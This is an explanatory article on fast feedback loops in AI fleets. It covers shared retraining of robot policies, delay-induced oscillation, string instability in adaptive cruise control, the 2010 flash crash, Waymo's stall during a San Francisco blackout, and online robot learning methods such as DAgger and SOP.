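# Fast feedback loops between sensing, autonomous action and shared learning in AI systems

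## What the feedback loop consists of

Many AI systems run as fleets of robots, vehicles or software agents that all use the same learned rule, called a policy, to choose what to do. The policy is usually a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn observations into actions. In some fleets, each machine also records what happened to it, and a central computer retrains the policy on everyone's records and sends the new version back out. This creates a feedback loop because today's actions shape the policy that will choose tomorrow's. The updates can spread both corrections and faults to every machine.

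An invented example from a warehouse shows the parts. One morning a robot lifts a damp cardboard box by its sides, and the bottom gives way. Five steps lie between that accident and a change in the whole fleet:

1. Sense. The robot's cameras and force sensors register the box.
2. Act. The policy selects a grip and the motors carry it out. The technical word for carrying out an action in the world is actuation.
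3. Record. The robot saves what it observed, what it did and how that turned out (together, its experience) and uploads the file.
4. Learn together. A central process, the shared learner, mixes this file with experience from the other robots and adjusts the weights, so that the failed grip becomes less likely on boxes that look damp.
5. Redeploy. The learner saves the result as a new checkpoint, meaning one saved version of the policy, and every robot downloads it.

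That afternoon all the robots lift damp boxes from underneath, including those that never dropped one. The example slightly overstates what the technology can do, because one dropped box would hardly change the weights of a large network. Pooling data across a fleet matters partly because it provides enough drops to learn from.

Google ran nearly this procedure with real robot arms. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes robots that practised reaching for a target and opening a door. Each robot had a copy of the same network, which estimated how good a given action would be in a given situation. The researchers added random noise to the chosen actions, so some attempts came out slightly better than before and others slightly worse. The robots sent records of their attempts to a central server, which used both the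 good and the bad ones to improve the network, and at regular intervals every robot took a fresh copy. A few hours of practice were enough for both tasks. The robots did not need to be told how a door handle works, but an engineer did have to write the objective function, the formula that scores each attempt. If that formula leaves something out, the training process does not correct the omission.

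### Three loops at different speeds

Retraining is the slow part of such a system. Each machine also has a much faster control loop, which runs from sensor to motor and back, typically within milliseconds to seconds. Levine (2016), in *Deep Learning for Robots*, reports a test of how much this loop helps on its own. His team had built a network that used a camera image and a possible motor command to predict whether a grasp would succeed. In one version, the arm took a single picture, chose a grip and executed it without looking again. In the other, it kept watching its gripper and adjusting its movement. Both versions learned from the same data. Without feedback, the arm failed on an average of 34% of its first 30 picks. Continuous correction during the movement, with no retraining, reduced failures to 18%.

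The retraining loop runs from experience to a new checkpoint and takes anywhere from minutes to months. In the grasping project it took about a day. The 14 arms practised, the team trained the network on the latest attempts, and the arms ran the new version the following day. The arms made more than 800,000 attempts this way over about 3,000 robot-hours. Newer systems can be much quicker. *SOP* (2026) describes robots that upload each episode as it ends and usually fetch new weights within seconds to tens of seconds, although a useful improvement still takes hours because it needs many rounds. A company that uses its customers' conversations only to train its next major model may need months.

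Software agents have a third way to pass on what happened, called the notes loop, which works without changing the model's weights. An agent that fills in customs forms might find that one website rejects dates with slashes and write that down in a shared file. Other agents read the file before they start their own forms and avoid the problem. The loop usually takes seconds to hours, depending mostly on how often the agents write and read notes, and wrong notes spread as fast as correct ones.

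The loops can't replace one another. Retraining won't catch a box that is already falling, and a control loop can help a robot recover from the same slip a hundred times a day, but the robot will keep slipping until somebody changes the policy. The loops also interact, because each new checkpoint changes how every control loop in the fleet responds.

### Feedback, delay and gain

In engineering, feedback means that some of a system's output returns as input. Negative feedback counteracts a deviation. For example, when a room falls below the thermostat's setting, the heating comes on and the shortfall shrinks. Positive feedback increases a deviation. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to be amplified again, which produces a howl.

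A learning fleet can have negative and positive feedback at once, and neither term means that the result is welcome or unwelcome. When dropped boxes lead to better grips, the feedback is negative. But as Levine points out, every decision a network makes also affects what it sees next. Suppose the warehouse policy starts to leave heavy boxes for the human staff. The fleet then collects fewer records of heavy boxes, the next checkpoint handles them worse, and the robots leave even more of them behind. This positive feedback can occur without any robot malfunctioning.

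Loop gain is the factor by which a deviation is multiplied on one trip round the loop. Suppose a cough into the microphone comes back from the loudspeaker at 0.8 times its original strength. After ten trips about a tenth of it is left. If it comes back at 1.25 times its strength, ten trips make it roughly nine times louder. Both cases are positive feedback, but only the one with a gain above one gets out of hand. Negative feedback can get out of hand too, if the correction is too strong. A heating system that answers a four-degree shortfall with ten degrees of warmth leaves the room six degrees too hot. The deviation has changed sign and grown by half, so the loop gain is −1.5, and what counts for stability is its size. (The mathematics of loop gain comes later, with the evidence on repeated retraining.)

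Delay is the time between making a change and sensing its effects. It often causes overcorrection. For example, a heating controller might read the thermometer every minute and, whenever the room is too cold, order enough heat to warm it by one more degree. If the radiators take twenty minutes to affect the reading, the controller will have ordered twenty degrees of warming by then, even if the room was only four degrees too cold. Each order was reasonable given the latest reading, but the readings did not yet reflect the heat already ordered.

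For a fleet, the corresponding quantity is the cycle time, which is the time from an action to the deployment of a policy trained on data from it. A short cycle time means that a known fault stays in service for less time, but also that a deviation with a gain above one grows faster, because the loop runs more times per week. Some consequences arrive late however fast the retraining is. If the warehouse retrains every day on dropped boxes, the robots may tighten their grip seven times before the first customer complains about crushed goods. The speed of retraining therefore matters less by itself than relative to how long harm takes to show up in the records.

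### Where the idea came from

Roboticists had thought about running some of a robot's software outside its body long before they could retrain fleets. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Tokyo built small humanoids whose bodies were separate from the computers that ran their high-level software. James Kuffner, then at Google, extended this idea at a robotics workshop in 2010. *Cloud Robotics and Automation*, a survey from the University of California, Berkeley, credits him with introducing the term "cloud robotics" that year.

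In his slides for *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots*, Kuffner (2010) proposed that robots hand their heavy computing to data centres over wireless networks. The robots would be cheaper and lighter, and their batteries would last longer. A robot could upload a picture of an unfamiliar object and get back its name, its mass and instructions for gripping it. Kuffner also wanted a shared library of skills and a way to mine the history of every connected robot, so his proposal already included the loop's recording and shared-learning steps. He listed latency and bandwidth as problems for robots with a remote brain, but noted that mobile data rates had risen from 64 kilobits to 150 megabits per second in ten years.

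Much of what he proposed to share was information that people or machines could look up, such as maps, object models and instructions. When one robot reported a change to a map, the others could use it immediately, without retraining. That part of the plan is closer to the notes loop. Google's 2016 experiments added a way for pooled experience to change the network itself. They also gave some evidence that varied experience helps. In one experiment, Levine and colleagues had each robot practise on a different door, and the final policy could open a door with a handle that none of the robots had practised on.

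Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, based a general argument about digital minds on the sharing of weights. He presented it in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, summarised in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), and again that November. An analog computer could save a great deal of energy by exploiting the quirks of one particular device, but what it learned would be lost when the device failed. It could pass on what it had learned only by having another device imitate its outputs, which Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls "a slow and painful process". Digital computers use more energy, but they can run exactly the same model on many machines, so thousands of copies can each train on different data and then average the changes that each would make to its weights.

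In a small example of this averaging, three copies of a network start out identical. After a day of different experiences, the first would raise the weight of a certain connection by 0.3, the second would raise it by 0.1, and the third would lower it by 0.1. The average is a rise of 0.1, and all three make that change. The same happens for every other connection, so the copies are identical again and can repeat the process the next day. This works because each connection does the same job in every copy. Two people have no such matching parts, so they have to share what they learn by talking.

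In a 2026 podcast interview, partly transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections would be "exchanging of the order of a trillion bits of information". A sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments' second-hand notes on one of his lectures. On those figures, one exchange of weights matches ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of uninterrupted talk at one sentence every five seconds. The copies wouldn't necessarily learn ten billion sentences' worth of useful information, since many of the weight changes may be tiny or redundant.

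Hinton put the argument more briefly in a remark that MIT Sloan quotes: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." Taken literally, that describes few of the chatbots people use. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a 2026 Korean essay in OhmyNews, objects that large language models do not learn in real time. Their weights change mainly when a company prepares a new release. A chatbot that seems to have learned from a conversation has usually stored some text and read it again later. The essay adds that different copies may need opposite changes to the same weight, and that the same calculation often gives slightly different results on different hardware.

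The point about timing is sound, and it limits how far Hinton's sentence applies to a chatbot in everyday use. The other two points are weaker. Averaging routinely handles opposite changes, as in the example above, though it dilutes what each copy learned. Tiny differences in arithmetic don't prevent copies from adopting the same weights. Hinton's mechanism does operate during training. It also operates during use only if someone has built the rest of the loop, as Google did for its robot arms, although the arms sent their records to a server, which made the weight changes.

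### Copies share faults too

Averaging gives some protection against a single bad lesson. If one copy in a thousand proposes an absurd change and the others propose none, the average contains only a thousandth of that change. Averaging gives no protection when all the copies have been misled in the same way, for instance by a camera that makes every wet box look dry, because the average of identical proposals is the same proposal. It also doesn't help if the fault comes from the learner itself or from an objective function that rewards the wrong thing.

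Every machine that runs a faulty checkpoint has the fault. A thousand human warehouse workers will misjudge different boxes on different days, and a colleague often notices. Robots with the same weights will tend to make the same misjudgement on the same rainy morning, and asking a second robot to check the first may not help much. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list this risk as "homogeneity and correlated failures". They say multi-agent systems are important partly because developers can easily duplicate software, so the vast cost of training one system pays off over millions of instances. They also warn that errors that would be tolerable in one system may compound when many agents interact.

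When the loop runs faster, the same download can correct errors sooner or spread them sooner. The result depends first on whether each pass through the loop makes the error smaller or larger, and then on whether anyone can detect a bad update before the whole fleet is running it.

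## From sensing to action, in one machine and in many

The control loop is the fastest loop in a fleet, and part of it can run outside the machine. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 two-armed robots that do jobs such as packing phones. They share one policy, which a central system retrains on the whole fleet's successes and failures. The policy runs in a data centre, so every robot has to send its observations there and wait for instructions.

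At the start of each control cycle, the robot takes three pictures, one from its head and one from each wrist, and reads 16 numbers from its joints and grippers. It sends these to a server with a written instruction for the task. The server runs the policy on these inputs (inference) and returns an action chunk, a list of 30 small movements. At 30 movements a second, one chunk covers a second of work. The robot carries out movements from the chunk, then starts the next cycle.

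Sending movements in chunks makes up for slow inference. Each movement lasts about 33 milliseconds, and the server usually needs several times as long to reply. If every reply held only one movement, the arm would stand still most of the time. But while the robot works through a chunk, it relies on old pictures. If the phone slides halfway through, the remaining movements still head for where the phone used to be. Longer chunks reduce waiting, but the robot also uses new pictures less often, and Levine's grasping arms failed almost twice as often without new pictures.

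### How delay turns correction into oscillation

Old information can do worse than cause a missed grip. It can make a deviation grow even though the controller is trying to remove it, as with the heating system that kept ordering more warmth. A one-line equation shows how much delay is too much:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here x(t) is the deviation at step t, for example how many millimetres too far to the right a gripper is. The controller works from a reading that is d steps old, and at each step it moves the gripper back by a share k of that reading. Suppose k is 0.8 and something knocks the gripper 10 mm off its line at step 0. The table shows its position from then on, where negative numbers mean it is too far to the left.

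| Step | No delay | Delay of 1 step | Delay of 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −14.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

Without delay, the deviation disappears almost at once. With a one-step delay, the gripper swings from side to side, but the swings get smaller. With a two-step delay, the swings get larger, and by step 15 the gripper is 32 mm too far to the left.

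The last column shows how this happens. For two steps the gripper stays where it is, because the old readings still show it on its line. The first correction then brings it to within 2 mm of the line. But the controller still has to act on two more readings of 10 mm, so it moves the gripper 8 mm to the left two more times. By the time a reading first shows the overshoot, the gripper is almost 16 mm off on the other side.

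With a delay of d steps, the deviation dies away only if k lies between 0 and 2·cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and about 0.62 with a delay of two. A correction of 0.8 is therefore below the limit for a delay of zero or one step, but above it for two. The case without delay is the one described by the loop gain in the previous section. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k, and the size of that factor is below one exactly when k is between 0 and 2.

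The formula comes from finding the value of k at which the deviation swings forever without growing or shrinking. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ into the equation gives zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + k = 0, and a steady swing needs a solution on the unit circle in the complex plane, z = e^(iθ). As k rises from zero, this first happens at θ = π/(2d+1), where k = 2·sin(θ/2) = 2·cos(dπ/(2d+1)). One full swing then takes 4d + 2 steps, so even a short delay can produce a slow oscillation. For long delays the limit is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the strongest correction that still lets the deviation settle.

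A designer can therefore get rid of the oscillation by using fresher readings or correcting more gently, but real deviations last longer with gentler correction.

### Robots driven from the cloud

The age of the information depends partly on how long messages take to travel between the robots and the data centre, which *Learning from Fleet Experience* timed in one run with all 96 robots. About 95% of the transfers that carried observations finished within 20 milliseconds. The replies took longer, with about 83% taking between 200 and 250 milliseconds and fewer than 1% taking more than a second.

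These times include waiting for data or for a calculation to finish, so they don't measure the network alone. The network probably accounts for little of the reply time. One observation contains about 0.45 megabytes of pictures, yet most observations arrived in a tenth of the time the much smaller lists of movements took to come back.

A reply time of 200 to 250 milliseconds is as long as six or seven movements. If a controller corrected its course 30 times a second using readings that old, the formula would let it remove only about a fifth to a quarter of the deviation at each step. The robots avoid this problem because each one waits for the reply to its current observation before it continues. A slow server therefore slows the work but doesn't by itself make the arm swing. If a robot finished a one-second chunk before sending new pictures, a quarter-second wait would make the job take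 about a quarter longer.

Waiting works on a bench because the phone usually stays put. It works less well in traffic, where other road users keep moving and a vehicle that stops becomes an obstacle.

The servers also process requests from several robots together, which makes better use of the hardware. They start on a group when it is full or when its oldest request reaches a time limit. One robot's delay can therefore depend on what the other 95 are doing, even though the robots work at separate stations.

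### Disturbances that grow along a line of cars

Robots at separate stations may share little more than a server, but cars share a road and traders share a market, so one machine's action becomes part of what the next machine senses. Problems can spread this way without any learning. In each of the cases that follow, the machines could have kept the same rules throughout.

A line of cars is the simplest case. If the front car slows down briefly, the car behind it brakes, and each car behind that brakes in turn. The line is string stable if the disturbance gets smaller on its way to the back, and string unstable if it can get larger. Small differences matter in a long line because the effect compounds from car to car. If every car amplifies a dip in speed 1.1 times, the dip is 6.7 times as large after 20 cars, so a 3 mph slowdown at the front becomes a 20 mph slowdown. If the factor were 0.9,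 about an eighth of the original slowdown would remain.

Many new cars have adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead without the driver touching the pedals. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers. A lead car followed a planned series of speed changes and the test car followed it under cruise control, for more than 1,200 miles in total. The manufacturers' software was a black box, so the researchers fitted a simple model to the recorded speeds:

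acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

T is the time gap the system tries to keep, which ranged from about half a second to two seconds. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to errors in distance and differences in speed. The model also includes a sensor delay of up to a second. With the fitted values, all seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances.

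The researchers checked the result on the road for one of the seven. Seven identical cars followed a lead vehicle at 50 mph, and the lead vehicle then slowed to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front of it. By the end of the line, the 6 mph drop had grown to 25 mph, or by a factor of about 1.23 per car. The last car fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the system handed control back to the driver. The fitted model had predicted a slowdown only to about 33 mph, so it understated the instability in this test.

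In the model, a slowdown can grow from car to car even without sensor delay. With the delay set to zero, a line of such cars is string stable only if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. The values that Gunter and colleagues fitted put this expression between 0.3 and 0.9 for every car and setting. The cars respond too gently for the distance they keep. When the vehicle ahead slows, the follower takes a while to match its speed, and the gap shrinks below the follower's target for the lower speed. To open the gap again, the follower has to drive slower than the vehicle ahead for a time, so the next car behind has a larger slowdown to deal with.

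Gentle correction helps when readings are late, as with the gripper, but it can cause problems in a line of cars, so a controller that works well for one machine may be a poor choice for a hundred in a row.

The finding has limits. The evidence for the other six models comes from fitted equations, and the real systems may behave differently in situations that the tests did not include. The rate of growth also varied a lot. In simulations of the same slowdown, one model's cruise control switched off in any line longer than four vehicles, while another stayed on in lines of up to 15. String instability also doesn't mean that every disturbance grows. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable, but moderately long lines of it could still damp some disturbances.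 Most importantly, human drivers also produce traffic jams with no apparent cause. The researchers left the comparison with people for later work and warned that the commercial systems might still be better than human drivers.

Automated cars can also shrink a disturbance. In an experiment that Gunter and colleagues cite, Stern and colleagues put a single autonomous vehicle among human drivers on a ring-shaped track, and it eliminated the stop-and-go waves. In November 2022 a research consortium tested the idea on a public motorway near Nashville with 100 specially equipped cars. The benefit is much harder to measure there than on a ring, because vehicles join, leave and change lanes, and researchers cannot repeat the same rush hour without the 100 cars. The ring experiment shows that automation does not have to make traffic waves worse, but it does not show how well the method works on a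 busy road.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In a market, machines affect one another through prices and trading volume. On 6 May 2010, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), and then recovered most of it. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in a joint report in September 2010.

That afternoon a large investor started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows the stock market) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

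High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts. Their algorithms normally hold a position only briefly, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. During one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, although few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Prices fell, and other buyers withdrew.

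At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, although some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. Five seconds is a long time for programs that trade many times a second, so the pause interrupted their trading with one another and gave buyers a chance to come back.

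According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, later studies concluded that high-speed algorithmic traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. This agrees with the sequence above, in which one investor's large order started the fall in an already nervous market, and the loop between volume and selling made its effect larger and faster.

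Hammond and colleagues treat the crash as one of the best-known historical examples of what they call destabilising dynamics among autonomous agents. They consider speed the feature that distinguishes flash crashes from bank runs and arms races, which also involve feedback. They expect more such instability as the number of fast-moving AI agents grows. Their concern is reasonable, but no one can tell from one crash among trading programs how often it will happen elsewhere. A system of fast agents may also be stable, as fast controllers with fresh readings often are.

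### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions.

Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained what had happened. Waymo's cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as one where everyone stops and takes turns, but sometimes a car also sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and had the cars pull over so that it could return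 them to their depots in groups.

Each request was sensible by itself, but a staff that can handle scattered requests may still fall behind when many arrive together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can answer 100 requests a minute and 90 arrive. Most cars get an answer within seconds. If demand rises by less than a quarter, to 110 requests a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front.

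At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had coped well early in the blackout but had trouble as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. At the time of the hearing, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

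Photographs showed the stalled robotaxis blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. A car whose request has been answered may still be unable to move until the one in front does. The commentary points out that the operators might have had to free cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as an independent case. Stopped cars could also have slowed the traffic and kept others at dark junctions for longer. That could plausibly have produced still more requests, though Waymo's account doesn't establish that it did.

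Reports differ on how many cars stalled. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), puts the number at more than 1,500 robotaxis. But Waymo had only a little over 800 vehicles in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The larger figure probably counts stops, and so includes some cars more than once. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site relaying a *Fast Company* investigation, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo's post gives the number of successful crossings but not the number of failures. If most of the stops GSMinfo reports happened at dark signals, there was about one long stop for every four or five successful crossings.

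SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a car in the way of a fire engine. Service stopped at 6 p.m., and people had to retrieve more than 60 vehicles by hand.

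The cars met the same unusual condition on the same afternoon, responded in the same way and depended on the same small group of people, so this could happen without a fault spreading from car to car. Human drivers also struggle at dark junctions, but they don't have to contact a central office before they cross. Waymo didn't cause all of the city's gridlock.

Waymo has since changed the cautious rule. Jain said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). That should remove much of the queue in the next blackout. It helps less in other emergencies, such as an earthquake, when the cars might all request help at once with different problems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road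 safety regulator, argues that the government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

### When buyers and sellers are both agents

Software agents that shop for people could be coupled in a similar way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a market such as insurance or household energy, in which a few sellers offer nearly the same service and many customers let AI agents choose. When one seller lowers its price slightly, the buyers' agents all switch to it. The seller responds to the rush by raising its price, so the agents move together to whichever seller is now cheapest. That seller also raises its price, and the cycle repeats.

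The framework presents this scenario as a hypothetical example and cites no real market of AI agents where it has happened.

Some made-up prices show why the loop might never settle. Seller A charges 99 and seller B charges 101, so every agent buys from A. Overnight, A raises its price by 2 because of the demand, and B, which has no customers, lowers its price by 2. Every agent then switches to B, and the next night the prices change back. The market repeats this two-day pattern for as long as everyone follows the same rules. Mathematicians call such a lasting repetition a limit cycle, which Hammond and colleagues list among the possible behaviours of systems with many agents.

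The agents only have to respond to the same price in the same way at about the same time, without communicating or planning together. If they checked prices on different days, or if some stayed with a seller for other reasons, each price change would move fewer customers and the sellers would have less to react to. People have always compared prices, but most do it rarely. An agent could do it every hour, and millions of agents might use the same few underlying models. People might not let their agents change insurer that often, though, and contracts, cancellation fees and paperwork would also slow the loop down.

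Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, along with automatic pauses like the one in 2010. The delays would give people and other agents more time to respond, but they need careful design because delay can also cause oscillation. If thousands of agents choose a seller on Monday and their purchases go through on Thursday whatever happens in between, they will be acting on Monday's price, much as the gripper kept moving in response to readings two steps old. A delay is more likely to calm the market if agents can see new prices during the wait and change their orders.

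## How robot fleets learn from pooled experience

Many robots first learn by imitating people. Someone operates the robot's arm by remote control, the robot records its pictures and the person's movements, and a network learns to produce similar movements from similar pictures. But the recordings mostly show situations that a skilled person gets into. If the network puts a charger into its box at a slight angle, the next picture shows a crooked charger, which may not appear in any of the recordings. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, and can lead to an even less familiar situation.

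### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot makes one decision a second and makes a wrong one with probability ε whenever the situation is familiar. In the worst case, it never returns to a familiar situation after its first error, and all its later decisions are wrong. The chance that it has made an error by step t is at most tε. Summing these chances over T steps gives an average of at most εT(T+1)/2 wrong decisions, so the total can grow with the square of the task's length. If ε is 0.001, this robot averages about 5 wrong decisions in a 100-second task and about 19 in a 200-second task. A robot that recovered immediately from every error would average 0.1 and 0.2.

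Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). In their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the policy runs the machine itself, and an expert states what they would have done in each situation it got into. The next version of the policy trains on these answers together with all the earlier data. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The authors proved a bound of this form:

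cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u·T·ε + a constant

Here ε is the average error that the best available policy would make on all the collected data, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can always straighten a charger in three seconds, u is about three seconds of lost work, however long the task is, and the bound grows only linearly with T. If the robot cracks the phone's screen, the rest of the task is lost whoever takes over, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

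The guarantee holds for the best policy the method produces over many rounds, which may not be the last one. It also requires enough data and a training procedure whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Mathematicians can prove that training meets this error condition for some simple models but not for large neural networks in general, so for modern robots the result is a guide to what data to collect.

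Judging every moment tires the expert, so robot builders often use a variant called human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). A person watches and takes control only when the robot is about to fail, and the policy learns from what the person does next.

A test in *SOP* suggests how valuable such data can be. It started with a policy trained on about 80 hours of demonstrations. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the policy's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of training on the robots' own attempts, with human corrections, raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Several robots may have worked in parallel during those three hours, but even ten would have produced only 30 hours of data. The corrections helped more per hour because they addressed errors this policy actually made.

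### Retraining while the robots work

*SOP* stands for "scalable online post-training". In its main trial, ten two-armed robots shared one policy. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. Their retraining loop worked as follows:

1. Each robot attempts its task while a person stands ready to take over. It keeps its pictures, its movements and any takeover in local storage until the episode (one attempt at the task) ends.
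2. The robot then uploads the complete episode and sends the shared learner a notice that new data have arrived.
3. The learner draws training examples from both the new episodes and a fixed stock of older demonstrations.
4. Training goes on all the time, and the learner publishes new weights every 25 training steps.
5. Each robot downloads the latest weights but switches to them only between episodes, so no record mixes the movements of two policies.

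The older demonstrations matter because a network that trains only on its latest experience can lose abilities it hasn't practised recently. Every task gets an equal share of the training examples. Within a task, the mix depends on the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the recorded movements:

share of new data = e^(α × loss on new data) / (e^(α × loss on new data) + e^(loss on old data))

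The constant α is above 1, which favours new data, and the software keeps the new data's share between 20% and 80%. If α were 2, for example, a loss of 0.5 on new data and 0.3 on old data would give the new data a 67% share. That share falls as the network improves on the new data.

AgiBot, the Chinese company that makes the robots, says on its web page about *SOP* that new weights arrive "within minutes", rather than the seconds to tens of seconds mentioned earlier. Either way, the transfer is only part of the cycle time. The robots had up to 500 seconds to fold a T-shirt, and data about a mistake in the first ten seconds stays on the robot until the attempt ends.

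After three hours, the robots succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts, depending on the kind of task. They also completed roughly twice as many attempts per hour as robots whose policies were trained without this loop. That rate excludes the time people spent setting up the next attempt.

The researchers tested the effect of fleet size separately, on grocery restocking only. One robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success, two needed 127 and four needed 72. They call this nearly linear, but four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one. Total robot time to reach 80% rose from 2.9 hours with one robot to 4.8 with four. But after three hours, the policy trained with four robots had a success rate of 92.5%, compared with 80.5% for one robot, perhaps because data from several robots made the policy less dependent on the quirks of a single workstation.

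### Learning from a score at the end

Human corrections take people's time, and training a policy only on corrections and successes leaves much of the robots' experience unused. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept SOP's arrangement of robots and cloud learner but trained the policy with reinforcement learning, which uses a score called a reward. The reward is 1 if an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise, so the policy can also learn from failed attempts.

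A single number after several minutes of work gives little information about which movement helped. In AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), a plain-language account of the project, the example is a robot making tea, which may fail near the end because of a poor grasp much earlier. To assign credit, the system trains a second network, the critic, which estimates the chance of eventual success if the robot carries out a certain chunk of movements in a certain situation. For each recorded chunk, the critic learns to match a target:

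target = reward earned during the chunk + discount × value of the situation afterwards

The discount is a number at or slightly below 1. Suppose a robot with a full teapot nearly always serves the tea, so that situation has a value of 0.9. A chunk that ends with a full teapot then gets a target of about 0.9, although it earned no reward itself. In later rounds of training, the chunk before it also gets a high target, and credit gradually spreads back to the first grasp.

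The value of a situation depends on what the robot does next, and the pooled records contain both good and bad continuations. The system therefore learns the distribution of estimated values and picks a percentile from it. If five recorded continuations had values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the average would be 0.56, while the 52nd percentile, which the system used on average in one test, would be 0.8. When the spread is wide, the estimate is uncertain, so the system picks a lower percentile to reduce the risk of training on overestimates. On long tasks, this method scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a version that learned a single number.

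The policy then moves towards actions that the critic rates highly:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × e^(critic's estimate / λ)

If the original policy was equally likely to choose either of two grips, the critic scores them 0.9 and 0.6, and λ is 0.3, the higher-scoring grip becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. A grip that the original policy would almost never use stays unlikely even if the critic scores it highly, which partly protects the robots when the critic wrongly gives high scores to unfamiliar grips.

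Wang and colleagues ran 16 robots for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of data. The robots restocked groceries in four ways, made tea, fruit juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. The learner sent out new weights every 50 training steps. The average score across all eight tasks was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for imitation alone and 0.85 for HG-DAgger. The same learning method scored 0.88 when it used only older records, without the live loop. The most direct measure of the loop's benefit is therefore 0.07 overall, or 0.12 on the four long tasks, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

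The scores for the grocery tasks are success rates. In the long tasks, human judges gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points and averaged them, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the cocktails were completed.

HG-DAgger did poorly on some of the long tasks despite the theory behind it. It scored 0.60 on tea, slightly below the 0.64 for plain imitation. Wang and colleagues suspect that people's corrections were inconsistent. If so, ε in the bound would stay large, because no single policy can match experts who respond differently to the same situation.

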